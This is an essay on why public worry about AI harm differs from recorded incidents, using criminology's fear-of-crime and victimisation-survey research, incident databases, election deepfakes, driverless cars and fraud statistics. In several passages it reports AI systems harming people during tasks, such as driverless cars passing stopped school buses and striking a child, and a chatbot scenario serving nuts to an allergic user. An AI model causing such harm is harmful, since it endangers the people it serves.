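# Why public and policymaker perceptions of AI harm differ from the incident record, and what victimisation surveys could add

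## Three measures of harm: worry, recorded incidents and victimisation surveys

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have contributed to harms as different as a car crash and a wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match, and nobody has a complete count of them. Researchers can measure harm in three ways. They can ask the public how worried it is, count the incidents that databases and authorities have logged, or run a victimisation survey. A victimisation survey, a method from criminology, asks a representative sample of people which defined harms they have suffered in a set period, whether or not anyone recorded them. These measures can disagree because people may worry a lot about rare harms and little about common ones they have suffered themselves.

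Criminologists have faced the same disagreement since the 1960s. In the United States, fear of crime is more common than victimisation, "often by orders of magnitude" (Warr, 2000, *Fear of Crime in the United States*). Women and the elderly also report more fear than young men, who are at greater risk, a pattern that Groff (2023), in *Fear of crime*, calls the risk–fear paradox. Much of the vocabulary that criminologists developed to make sense of this also applies to AI.

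### Worry, perceived risk and general concern

Worry is an emotional response to the prospect of suffering harm; criminologists call it fear of crime. Perceived risk is a person's estimate of how likely they are to suffer the harm. General concern is the judgement that something is a problem for society, whether or not one expects to suffer from it. People often confuse the three in everyday speech, and for a long time researchers did too. Ferraro and LaGrange (1987), in *The Measurement of Fear of Crime*, reviewed fifteen years of studies and found that broad questions about fear and broad questions about risk were only moderately correlated. Yet many of the studies had used measures of risk to measure fear.

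Surveys can ask separately about worry, perceived risk and general concern. To measure worry about AI fraud, an interviewer might ask, "In the past month, have you felt worried that someone would use AI to cheat you out of money?" To measure perceived risk, the interviewer might ask, "How likely is it that someone will do so in the next twelve months?" To measure general concern, the interviewer might ask, "How big a problem is AI fraud in this country?" Someone who never answers calls from unknown numbers could reply "no", "very unlikely" and "very big" without contradicting herself.

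Actual survey questions are often less precise. Since the 1960s, the polling firm Gallup and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, have asked Americans whether there is anywhere within a mile of home "where you would be afraid to walk alone at night". According to Warr, about 40 to 50 percent said yes each year over roughly three decades. Critics point out that the question is hypothetical, covers only the night and does not mention crime.

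Warr argues that fear is an emotion, a feeling of alarm or dread, and that perceived risk is one of its causes. He objects to Ferraro and LaGrange's definition, which included any negative emotional reaction to crime or its symbols, because it doesn't distinguish fear from anger or sadness. The same objection applies to AI, because someone who is angry that software screened out her job application may not be afraid.

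Perceived risk alone does not produce much fear either. When Warr and his colleague Mark Stafford asked residents of Seattle about particular offences in the early 1980s, burglary came top and murder came low on the list. The pattern made sense once they modelled fear as a product:

fear of an offence ≈ perceived seriousness × perceived risk

Respondents thought murder very serious but unlikely, and its low perceived likelihood reduced the product of the two ratings. Burglary scored fairly high on both. If worry about AI works in the same way, a moderate level of worry could come from a serious harm that people think unlikely or a minor one that they expect soon, and answers to a single question about "AI" would not show which. A question about the respondent's own safety would also miss what Warr calls altruistic fear, such as a parent's fear for a child. He thought it might be as widespread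 as fear for oneself, and complained that hardly anyone collected data on it.

### The dark figure and the first victimisation surveys

The dark figure is the harm that occurs but never enters official or public records. The term comes from criminology, where it meant offences that the police never heard about. *Surveying Victims* (2008), the National Research Council's review of the American victimisation survey, describes how limited national crime data were in the late 1960s. Local police forces sent the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) monthly totals for seven categories of crime. Except for homicide, the national figures included no information about the victims or the circumstances. Criminologists suspected that the dark figure was large and that some crimes were much more likely than others to go unrecorded. If so, the recorded crimes would be a poor guide to the rest.

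Recorded crime totals also changed with administrative procedures. New York City centralised its handling of complaints in 1950, and within a year recorded robberies had risen by 400 percent and burglaries by 1,300 percent.

In the mid-1960s, President Lyndon Johnson's commission on law enforcement hired NORC to survey 10,000 households. Interviewers asked whether anyone in the household had been a victim of crime in the past year and whether the police knew. According to the National Research Council, the answers implied about three times as many burglaries as the police had recorded, twice as many aggravated assaults and larger thefts, and 50% more robberies. The report on the survey, *Criminal Victimization in the United States* (Ennis, 1967), found that nearly half of the crimes had gone unreported, although the mix of offences was similar to that in police statistics.

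That resemblance is somewhat reassuring for anyone who has only records, but it did not hold for every offence. Victims left about nine in ten consumer frauds unreported to the police, compared with about one in ten car thefts. The most common reason for not reporting was a belief that the police could do nothing.

The Commission wanted a second measure of crime alongside police figures, and hoped that governments would one day track crime as precisely as unemployment. Five years after its report, the government surveyed 72,000 households in the National Crime Survey, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *1972 National Crime Survey* (2020). The survey continues today as the National Crime Victimization Survey. The Netherlands began a national survey in 1973 and Britain in 1982, and an international survey followed in 1988.

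In *The hedgehog and the fox*, Van Dijk and de Castelbajac (2015) conclude that large victimisation surveys need a government under pressure to act on crime, and experts who accept victims as credible witnesses. They trace an early attempt to Finland, where Gallup asked about recent experience of crime in 1945, but nobody followed it up for two decades or more. In the United States, the American Bar Association at first dismissed the idea that victims could help to measure crime, because they were lay people. Some English promoters of the phrase "dark figure" used it as an argument against asking victims, as De Castelbajac (2014) recounts in *Brooding Over the Dark Figure of Crime*.

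### What the AI databases record

For AI, the nearest thing to police statistics is a handful of public databases. A recorded incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm and which a database or authority has logged. The most widely used definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, draw the line between actual and potential harm:

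- An AI incident is an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to rights that the law protects, or to property, communities or the environment.
- An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident. Near misses belong here.

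The definition of an incident is broad. Health includes mental health, damage to a person's reputation counts as a breach of rights, and financial loss counts as harm to property. The definition covers both malfunctions and deliberate misuse of a system.

The AI Incident Database defines incidents more broadly than the OECD does. The database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects press and other third-party reports, and human editors decide what to include. They also accept "near harm" as an incident, as Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The database therefore lists Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an incident, whereas the OECD would call a near miss a hazard. In 2024 the database held over 750 incidents, built from more than 3,000 reports. Very few people do this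 work. The database lists two incident editors and credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, while the next named contributor has 93.

People also curate the second large collection, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. AIAAIC describes itself as an independent public interest initiative. Anyone may submit a case, and the editors review each one against set criteria. On its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC asks especially for cases of demonstrable harm and cases in which secrecy about a system contributed to a controversy or backlash. An entry may therefore document a public controversy in which nobody has shown any harm.

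The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor runs largely without editors. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a commercial service processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then sort the groups that involve AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, check the individual articles, and merge similar cases. The process yields around 10 incidents or hazards a day from about 1,000 AI events, although the same page elsewhere gives an average of 30.

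The size of the record depends heavily on how incidents are counted. Around September 2026, the OECD's monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the monitor's data with both curated collections, removed monitor reports in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The two curated collections supplied 2,872 of these and the monitor 6,129, so about two thirds of the merged record comes from automated reading of the news.

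One incident can also have many victims. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm wrongly accused many families of fraud. Paeth and colleagues use the case to ask whether editors should log one incident or one for every family. Allmendinger and colleagues count an ongoing episode, including any later lawsuits, as one incident. Either rule is defensible, but counting each episode once means that a single entry can represent a minor injury to one pedestrian or the ruin of thousands of households.

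AI harm also has a dark figure, meaning incidents that go unrecorded. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page says that incidents reported in the media and academic publications are probably a small subset of the total, since many never become public. The size of the databases does not show how closely recorded incidents track the total.

### Counts, rates and prevalence

A count is the number of events. A rate is a count divided by a denominator that measures the opportunities for the event to happen, such as the number of residents, miles driven or uses of a product. When the denominator is the amount of use, it measures exposure, or contact with the technology. Prevalence is the share of people who suffered a harm at least once in a period.

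Suppose that a town of 50,000 adults takes up an AI booking assistant, which now and then charges the wrong person's card.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the assistant (denominator) | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Wrong charges (count) | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong charges per 100,000 requests (rate) | 10 | 5 |
| Adults wrongly charged at least once | 80 | 150 |
| Share of adults wrongly charged (prevalence) | 0.16% | 0.30% |

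Incidents have doubled, but use has quadrupled, so the rate per request has halved. The company can truthfully advertise an assistant twice as safe as last year's, even though a resident can rightly complain that her chance of a wrong charge has nearly doubled. A regulator comparing two products needs the rate per use, while an office that helps victims needs the count or the prevalence.

Similarly, in the real record, the OECD notes that AI incidents seem to attract more media attention than before, yet have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share drops if newspapers print more about AI company profits, even when no system has become safer, so usage figures would be a better denominator than news coverage.

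The choice of denominator matters for crime rates too. The encyclopedia entry *Crime Rates* explains that police-based rates in the United States usually use all residents as the denominator, while the victimisation survey often uses only those aged twelve and over.

Countries differ in which figure they publish from victimisation surveys. Van Dijk and de Castelbajac describe an American survey designed to estimate the number of crimes under legal definitions, with samples of 20,000 to 60,000. The early European surveys sampled 1,000 to 4,000 people, asked about crime in everyday words, and reported the share of people victimised in the past twelve months.

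### Where the measures can part company

Researchers can already compare these measures for crime. NORC's *Explore crime, fear, and police contact* is a public tool that combines reported, unreported and perceived crime from three surveys. Comparing AI worry directly with AI incident counts leaves out victimisation, and so confuses the gap between worry and victimisation with the gap between victimisation and recorded incidents. Worry might exceed the record because people are too worried, because the record is incomplete, or both.

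| Gap | Example from crime | What it might look like for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worry above victimisation | Far more Americans fear crime than suffer it | Many people dread blackmail with a faked video and few experience it |
| Worry below victimisation | Young men report less fear than women although they run more risk | Many people lose money through a chatbot's bad advice and few give it a thought |
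| Victimisation above records | The 1960s survey found about three times as many burglaries as the police had recorded | Victims of voice-cloning scams tell nobody, or never learn that AI was involved |

There are four competing explanations for these gaps. The first is that people fear more AI harm than occurs because vivid cases inflate their sense of the danger. The second is that common AI harms go unnoticed or unreported, so the public may be closer to the truth than the databases. The third is that stated worry expresses a general unease about where society is heading rather than an expectation of personal harm, in which case a low victimisation figure would not refute it. The fourth is that people are worried about dangers that have not yet come about, which no count of past incidents can measure.

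## The view that people fear more AI harm than occurs

The best evidence that people overestimate AI harm comes from crime, where pollsters have asked about fear for sixty years and victimisation surveys provide a measure of actual crime to compare it with. *Perception and Reality* (Lopez and Graham, 2026), a report for the Council on Criminal Justice, an American research organisation, compares Gallup's polls with national crime rates. Since 1989 Gallup has asked whether there is more crime in the country than a year earlier. In the 1990s the answers roughly followed the crime rate, and the share who saw a rise fell from 89 percent in 1992 to 42 percent in 2001. But between 2005 and 2024, when crime fell in nearly every year, an average of 69 percent of respondents said it had gone up.

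Fear for one's own safety has also fallen less than violent crime has. In 1993 the national victimisation survey found 79.8 violent victimisations per 1,000 people, and 43 percent of Gallup's respondents were afraid to walk alone at night near home. By 2024 the victimisation rate had dropped by about 70 percent, to 23.3, but 35 percent of respondents were afraid, the same share as in 1968. Crime not reported to the police can't easily explain the difference, because the survey counts it too.

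Public concern about crime does respond to some real changes. Lopez and Graham found that it followed large swings in the homicide rate, including the fall from 2023 to 2024. Each additional type of crime a household had suffered in the past year was associated with about 30 percent higher odds of believing that national crime was rising. On average, about 20 percent more people believed crime was rising in the country than in their own area. People can judge their own area partly from experience, but they know about the rest of the country mostly from the news. Few people have much direct experience of AI harm, so their beliefs about it may resemble their beliefs about national crime.

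### Why a fearful group need not be mistaken

The risk–fear paradox looks like further evidence of error, since women and older people seem to have the odds backwards.

The standard reply comes from Warr's model, in which fear is the product of perceived seriousness and perceived risk. Suppose a man of 25 puts his chance of being robbed this year at 4 percent and the seriousness at 3 out of 10, because he expects to lose a phone. A woman of 80 puts her chance at 2 percent but the seriousness at 8, because a fall could break her hip. The products are 12 for him and 16 for her, so she is more afraid even though her estimated risk is half his, and neither of them is mistaken.

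Her fear may also lower her risk. If she stays in after dark, the victimisation figures will show that she is rarely robbed, but not how often she would be robbed if she went out as much as he does.

The paradox looks less consistent in recent data. *Fear of Crime in the U.S.* (Lopez and Graham, 2026) reports a YouGov poll that asked 2,000 Americans about 27 offences. Women were more worried than men about every offence except online theft, and the largest difference was for sexual assault, which women suffer more often than men. Older people were generally less worried than younger people, mainly because they worried less about sexual assault and murder.

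The seriousness of a crime can't explain every answer, though. In the same survey, 6 percent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that someone would murder them. The United States has thousands of homicides a year in a population of well over 300 million, so nearly all of these respondents overestimated the likelihood. Some may have answered carelessly, since a few percent of careless answers is normal in an online survey. Showing that people overestimate AI harm requires evidence of such errors in perceived risk, not just a high level of worry.

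### How rare harms come to seem common

A well-studied cause of such errors is the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how often something happens by how easily one can recall or imagine an example. Warr draws on experiments by the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues, in which people greatly overestimated deaths from tornadoes, floods and homicide and underestimated deaths from heart disease and diabetes. A flood is usually more memorable than a death from diabetes.

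News coverage makes some examples much easier to recall than others. Slovic's group reported that diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides did, while newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on diseases. Editors prefer to cover serious crimes, which happen less often than minor ones. They also tend to report the number of crimes rather than the rate, so readers can't work out their own risk even from accurate stories.

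In the early 1980s Warr found the same pattern when he compared perceived and actual crime in four American cities. A power function described the relation:

perceived frequency = a × (actual frequency)^b

When b is between 0 and 1, the curve flattens as crimes become more common. With the invented values a = 10 and b = 0.5, people would estimate a rate of 20 per 100,000 residents for an offence whose true rate is 4, and 500 for one whose true rate is 2,500. They would still rank the two correctly, as Warr's respondents largely did.

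The formula predicts that people overestimate rare, dramatic AI harms, such as blackmail with a faked video, and underestimate common, dull ones, such as a chatbot's wrong advice about a tax form. Anyone who uses it to discount public worry about the first kind of harm also has to accept that the public probably worries too little about the second.

Availability affects how each person judges risk. In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a theory, the social amplification of risk, of how communication between people also shapes those judgments. An event leads to reports, pictures and official statements. Scientists, journalists, campaigners and agencies select from these, add their own interpretation and pass them on, and at each step the message may grow stronger or weaker. The public then reacts, perhaps by avoiding a product or demanding a law, and the reaction causes further damage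 and more news. Amplification is strongest after a signal event, an incident that people take as a sign of wider danger. The theory also covers hazards that seem less serious as the message spreads, because people don't find them worth repeating.

A small example comes from the AI Incident Database's blog, where Atherton (2026) reviewed 108 newly added incidents in *AI Incident Roundup* on 2 February 2026. Many were scams in which a faked celebrity or politician endorsed an investment, and one section was headed "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), who include a member of the organisation behind the database, were uneasy that the Guardian had called an informal blog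 post a "study".

Newspapers reported striking scams, editors collected the reports, and one editor described what he saw in the collection. Each step was understandable, but nobody had a figure for the number of attempted frauds, the share that used deepfakes or the number of people who lost money. As a result, a pattern in press coverage looked like a measurement of crime. The headline may still have been right. The next roundup, the May *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), described the records as only a fraction of what happens.

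It is harder to show that such coverage changes what people believe. Warr found hardly any research that measured both what people read and how afraid they became afterwards, and warned that the correlation between fear and watching television might only reflect differences between viewers, such as age. The best study he knew of, by the psychologist Linda Heath in 1984, sampled newspaper readers in 36 cities. Readers were more afraid when their paper emphasised sensational or random crimes nearby, but reports of sensational crimes elsewhere seemed to reassure them. Distance may reassure people less about AI, since someone who clones voices in one country can telephone victims in another.

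### The Australian survey of AI-enabled crime

The most direct evidence on fear of AI-enabled crime comes from an Australian Institute of Criminology study, *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes* (Voce, Voce and Morgan 2026). It analysed 6,292 adult internet users' answers to questions about AI, which were part of a larger cybercrime survey in July and August 2024. The researchers set quotas for age, sex and place of residence and weighted the results, but some respondents came from panels that did not recruit at random, and the researchers are cautious about generalising to all Australians.

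| Statement | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| Worried about AI being used to cause them harm | 51.5% |
| Worried about falling victim to a crime involving AI | 49.7% |
| Likely to be a victim of such a crime in the next 12 months | 18.7% |

The results depended heavily on the question, with many more people saying they were worried than saying they expected to become victims within twelve months. On the twelve-month question, 34.6 percent neither agreed nor disagreed and another 15.4 percent didn't know or didn't respond, so half the sample gave no forecast.

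Respondents also considered 18 specific misuses of AI. They most often expected location tracking (45.5 percent) and password cracking (44.5 percent) to affect them or someone they knew. A high figure on this question is compatible with a modest view of one's own risk. If a respondent and 19 friends and relatives each have an independent 2 percent chance of being targeted, the chance that at least one of them is targeted is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 percent. Criminals can also target someone without succeeding.

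The group differences don't match the familiar pattern for street crime. Where the sexes differed, men were more likely than women to think a misuse was common and to expect it to affect them or someone they knew. Respondents under 35 were generally the least likely to expect this. Those over 50 often thought particular misuses were less common than younger people did, or didn't know how common they were, but were more likely than the youngest group to expect themselves or people they knew to be targeted. Voce and colleagues suggest that some older people feel vulnerable even when they are unsure how common the crimes are, which is close to Warr's point about seriousness. Among respondents aged 25 to 49, those with children at home were more likely to expect crimes such as grooming by an adult who uses AI to pose as a child, which looks like altruistic fear.

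People who had used more than three AI apps in the past year were less worried than those who had used fewer or none. Of these heavier users, 40.5 percent disagreed that they were likely to become victims within twelve months, compared with 26 to 30 percent in the other groups. Familiarity may reassure people, or worried people may avoid AI. Earlier Australian research found that frequent users of online platforms were more likely to fall victim to cybercrime. If the same is true of AI, the least worried people are also the most exposed, which is a form of the risk–fear paradox.

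Voce and colleagues think that respondents probably overestimate their risk of AI-enabled crime, "much like more traditional forms of crime". They argue by analogy because the bulletin contains no rate of AI-enabled victimisation to compare with the 18.7 percent of respondents who expected to experience such a crime in the next twelve months. The nearest figures it quotes support different conclusions. In a separate survey of 1,651 Australian adults, 3.7 percent said that someone had made, posted or threatened to post deepfake pornography of them, which is well below 18.7 percent but covers only one crime. In the cybercrime survey itself, about one in five respondents said that someone had compromised their financial accounts in the previous twelve months, nearly the same share as expected an AI-enabled crime. That expectation was reasonable if AI played a part in most of those cases, but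 much too high if it played a part in few. A survey would need to measure worry and AI victimisation in the same people to settle the matter.

### Election deepfakes

Fears about AI in elections can be compared with what happened afterwards. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and said AI was amplifying it. Half of the Australian respondents thought fake videos of public figures, made to manipulate opinion, were common.

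In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In one, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI clone of it to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated what it would cost to make similar material without AI, using actors or photo editors, and the estimate never exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, an American educational group, which found that cheap conventional fakes were used seven times as often as AI in misinformation about the 2024 US election.

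Kapoor and Narayanan explain the result through demand. False political content mostly reaches people who already agree with it and don't need a convincing video, so cheaper production does little to win over anyone else. They add that experts gave similar warnings before the 2020 US election and after new language models were released in 2019 and 2023, but that the predicted floods of misinformation never came. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* likewise argues that people have overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes.

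The 78 cases are weak evidence about the total, however, because they are the ones that journalists noticed. The study acknowledges that the small number could mean a small problem or a database with many gaps. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, has 133 entries. The study also did not measure whether anyone believed the fakes or voted differently, and the fact that a fake could have been made cheaply without AI doesn't show that the AI version was harmless. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) supports the finding that creators often make their use of AI obvious, partly to limit legal and reputational risks, but it also documents hostile uses that don't depend on deceiving the viewer, which a count of deceptive videos would miss.

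Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterms, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That was more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle, which implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000. The reassuring evidence from 2024 therefore comes from a period when American campaigns had barely begun to pay for such material. Over 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). The number of advertisements is also uncertain. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified at least 164 by early September, using news reports, disclaimers and its own monitoring, and called this an undercount.

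The feared effect on the results was still not obvious. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, described lifelike advertisements that mocked James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, with words he had never spoken. Talarico won, although he was among the most deepfaked candidates of the year. Republican-affiliated groups had produced 90 percent of the AI advertisements in Deck's figures, but Republicans lost heavily across the country. Javaid (2026) drew the conclusion stated in the title, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, although Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

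Researchers can't tell from the election result alone what effect the advertisements had. Talarico might have won by more without them, and his party did well for many other reasons. To estimate the effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see the advertisements. The midterms are, however, evidence against the stronger fear that AI fakes would overwhelm every other influence on the vote.

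### Driverless cars

Driverless cars allow a fairer comparison between fear and actual harm, because crashes are visible and can be counted per mile driven. Polls by the American Automobile Association have repeatedly found that most US drivers would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the cities it serves. If its figures are right, passengers who fear a Waymo more than an ordinary taxi are wrong about which is safer.

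News selection could easily produce that mistake. The 108 incidents that Atherton reviewed in February included Waymo cars that had reportedly killed a cat, blocked traffic during a power cut, passed stopped school buses at least 19 times and struck a child near a school. Some of these were serious. But international databases don't record human drivers who run over cats, and the list doesn't show how many miles the Waymo cars had driven. Abraham and colleagues found 565 media reports about 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2014 and early 2025, more than seven per incident. California does record the miles that test vehicles drive and requires companies to report collisions, so Abraham and colleagues could test media-based counts against mandatory reports.

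Even so, the poll and the crash rate don't measure quite the same thing. Waymo has an interest in the outcome of its comparison, and the result depends on how it estimates crashes that human drivers never reported. Results from the cities where it operates may not apply to snow or country roads. Deaths per mile are so rare that a fleet needs a very long record for a reliable comparison. The poll question also covers "self-driving" vehicles in general, so some respondents may be thinking of private cars with driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision, and Waymo's record is no guide to those. Others may accept that a crash is unlikely but still dread sitting in a car they can't stop.

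## The view that common AI harms go unnoticed and unreported

A driverless car crash is hard to miss, but many other AI harms go unnoticed or unreported. A jobseeker rejected by a program may assume that better candidates applied, and a man who sends money to a scammer using a cloned voice may be too embarrassed to tell his family. If such cases are common, people could worry too much about the AI harms they read about and still worry too little about AI harm overall.

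### Precedents from crime

For decades, fraud and domestic violence received much less attention than street crime. The question pollsters ask about walking alone at night doesn't measure fear of either, and victims rarely reported fraud to the police.

Even the early victimisation surveys missed much of the violence at home. Some victims didn't think of an attack by a partner as a crime, and others had to answer with the attacker in the room. When the US government redesigned its national survey in the early 1990s, it added direct questions about attacks by relatives and acquaintances. Respondents then described many more of these attacks because interviewers asked about them in words that victims recognised, not because the violence had suddenly increased.

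AI harms can share the features that kept these crimes hidden. They often happen in private, and the victim may have trusted the person or product responsible.

### From a harm to a database entry

Before a harm appears in a database, the victim usually has to notice it, suspect that AI played a part, know where to report it, and do so. A journalist then has to cover the case, and the people who run the database have to accept it.

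Suppose an AI system harms 1,000 people and half of the remaining cases drop out at each of five steps. Then 500 people notice the harm, 250 suspect AI, 125 report it, about 62 cases reach the press, and about 31, or 3 percent of the total, enter the database.

The losses also distort comparisons between harms and trends over time. If a second harm is equally common but so dramatic that 80 percent of cases pass each step, the database will list about 328 of them, ten times as many as of the first. If the share of cases passing each step rose from 50 to 60 percent for the first harm, its entries would rise from 31 to 78 even with no change in the number of victims.

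Cases can skip stages. A researcher may discover a biased system that none of its victims suspected, and a lawsuit can bring a case to the press without any report to the authorities. But there is evidence that cases are lost at every stage.

People are least likely to notice a harm that builds up slowly or results from a decision they never see. In a UK public survey, only 18 percent of respondents knew that AI plays a part in decisions about welfare benefits. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion rarely produces a distinct event that anyone could report. All its cases came from third parties such as journalists, litigants and regulators, and none included a child's own account.

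People who know they have lost money to fraud may still not suspect AI. The FBI warns that AI-made content is increasingly difficult to detect, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center first counted complaints that mention AI in its 2025 figures. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that these made up 22,364 of 1,008,597 complaints (2.2 percent) and $893 million of $20.9 billion in losses (4.3 percent). The average loss in a complaint that mentioned AI was about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average. Criminals may use AI in their more lucrative schemes, or people who lose a lot may look harder for an explanation. The bureau says its AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. But some victims may blame AI for an ordinary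 forgery, which would inflate the figures.

### Why victims don't report

The best evidence on reporting comes from cybercrime in general. *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (Voce and Morgan 2026) describes a survey of 10,593 adult internet users between May and July 2025. Because many people don't know what "malware" means, its questions were about symptoms, such as files going missing or programs opening by themselves. Of the respondents, 45.5 percent had experienced some form of cybercrime in the previous twelve months.

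Few of these victims officially reported to the police or to ReportCyber, the national online portal. The table shows how many reported their most recent incident and some of the reasons the others gave for not doing so.

| Type of cybercrime | Made an official report | Not serious enough, not a crime, or could deal with it themselves | Did not know they could report it | Ashamed or embarrassed |
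|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online abuse and harassment | 11.7% | 61.8% | 17.0% | 9.9% |
| Malware | 7.0% | 62.4% | 15.2% | 5.1% |
| Identity crime and misuse | 13.0% | 49.9% | 21.8% | 5.2% |
| Fraud and scams | 13.7% | 39.5% | 20.6% | 16.0% |

By comparison, Australian victims reported 75 percent of house break-ins and 84 percent of vehicle thefts to the police in 2023–24. Insurance explains part of the difference, since a claim for a stolen car often requires a police report, while most cybercrime victims lost no money directly. But only 23.3 percent of scam victims who lost money made an official report. About one in five of the scam victims who didn't report thought the authorities couldn't do anything.

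Harms that victims don't report to the police may still be known to others. More than four in ten victims of identity crime sought help from a bank or other financial institution, and about as many told a friend or relative. Banks may therefore have much better records of some AI-enabled fraud than any public database.

People harmed by AI in ways that aren't criminal have no obvious equivalent of ReportCyber. In March 2026, volunteers at the Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch tried to fill this gap by opening the *AI Harms Register*, an online form for people who have experienced harm from AI tools. Such a register can collect cases that newspapers wouldn't report. It can't show how common such harms are, because people choose whether to fill in the form and most of those harmed will never hear of it. The group also says it wants to use the cases in its campaign for more protection,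 which may attract people who share its views.

### Press coverage and admission

Journalists cover some incidents heavily and others hardly at all. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted between one and 58 reports for each of the 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. Sensational cases that the public easily understands, such as deepfake impersonations, probably get too much coverage. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, suggest that the press hears less about bad decisions during a system's development because companies have little reason to publicise them. Students and employees who use AI against the rules also have good reason to hide it.

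A few editors decide what enters the AI Incident Database, and they also do much of the searching for incidents. Anyone can submit a report, but Richards and colleagues found that most submitters had sent only one, while a handful had sent hundreds. The most active were current or former editors. An incident that none of these people come across may never enter the database, even if a local newspaper has covered it.

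The databases' definitions exclude harms that build up gradually, such as a decline in critical thinking or in illustrators' income. Li and colleagues point out that both curated collections define an incident as a single event, and that AIAAIC also requires it to be sudden.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies often know about failures that never reach the press and could fill some of these gaps, but they rarely do. Richards and colleagues found that developers or deployers had officially responded to only 5.8 percent of the incidents added to the AI Incident Database since it began logging such responses in 2023.

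Allmendinger and colleagues looked for the missing information in companies' regular filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Registered companies must describe their material risks in these filings, and misleading statements can make them liable. The researchers sorted the incidents in their merged collection and the warnings in 18,229 filings into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether it had warned investors about that type of risk.

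In 950 cases (50 percent), the company warned of the risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In another 845, it warned of the risk both times, usually without making any specific change to the passage after the incident. The company itself reported the incident in only 33 cases, or 1.7 percent.

The disclosure rule explains much of this. It covers material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, so harm to other people counts only if it threatens to cost the company money. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as crashes or false answers, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation or the concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms reportedly cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. The sites lost revenue,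 but the filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, didn't cover that type of harm.

Similarly, people who fall for deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook lose the money, and the law largely protects platforms from liability for what others post. An incident that ruins a family may also be trivial compared with the revenue of a very large company. Amazon had warned of the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents.

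Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, although it was 96 percent for harms to society from 2024 onwards. The test for a match is also generous, since a general warning about inaccurate chatbots counts as disclosure of every later case of chatbot inaccuracy.

These results show that companies' filings to investors would be a poor substitute for asking victims. The filings also leave out privately held companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The results can't measure the dark figure of unreported harms, because every incident in the study had already entered a database.

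### What people see and miss in generative AI

People can't worry about or report a type of harm they don't recognise. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) tested whether 960 American participants could recognise such harms. Each participant, surveyed in August 2025, read one of 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, most of them based on real incidents. Some read only about the task, such as cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, and had to say what could go wrong. The rest also read what went wrong, in this case a recipe containing nuts, and judged how likely it was.

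Participants who had to imagine a failure mostly thought of bad answers. About 27 percent of responses mentioned false information and 28 percent mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output. Very few mentioned malicious use, or developers collecting and using people's data without consent.

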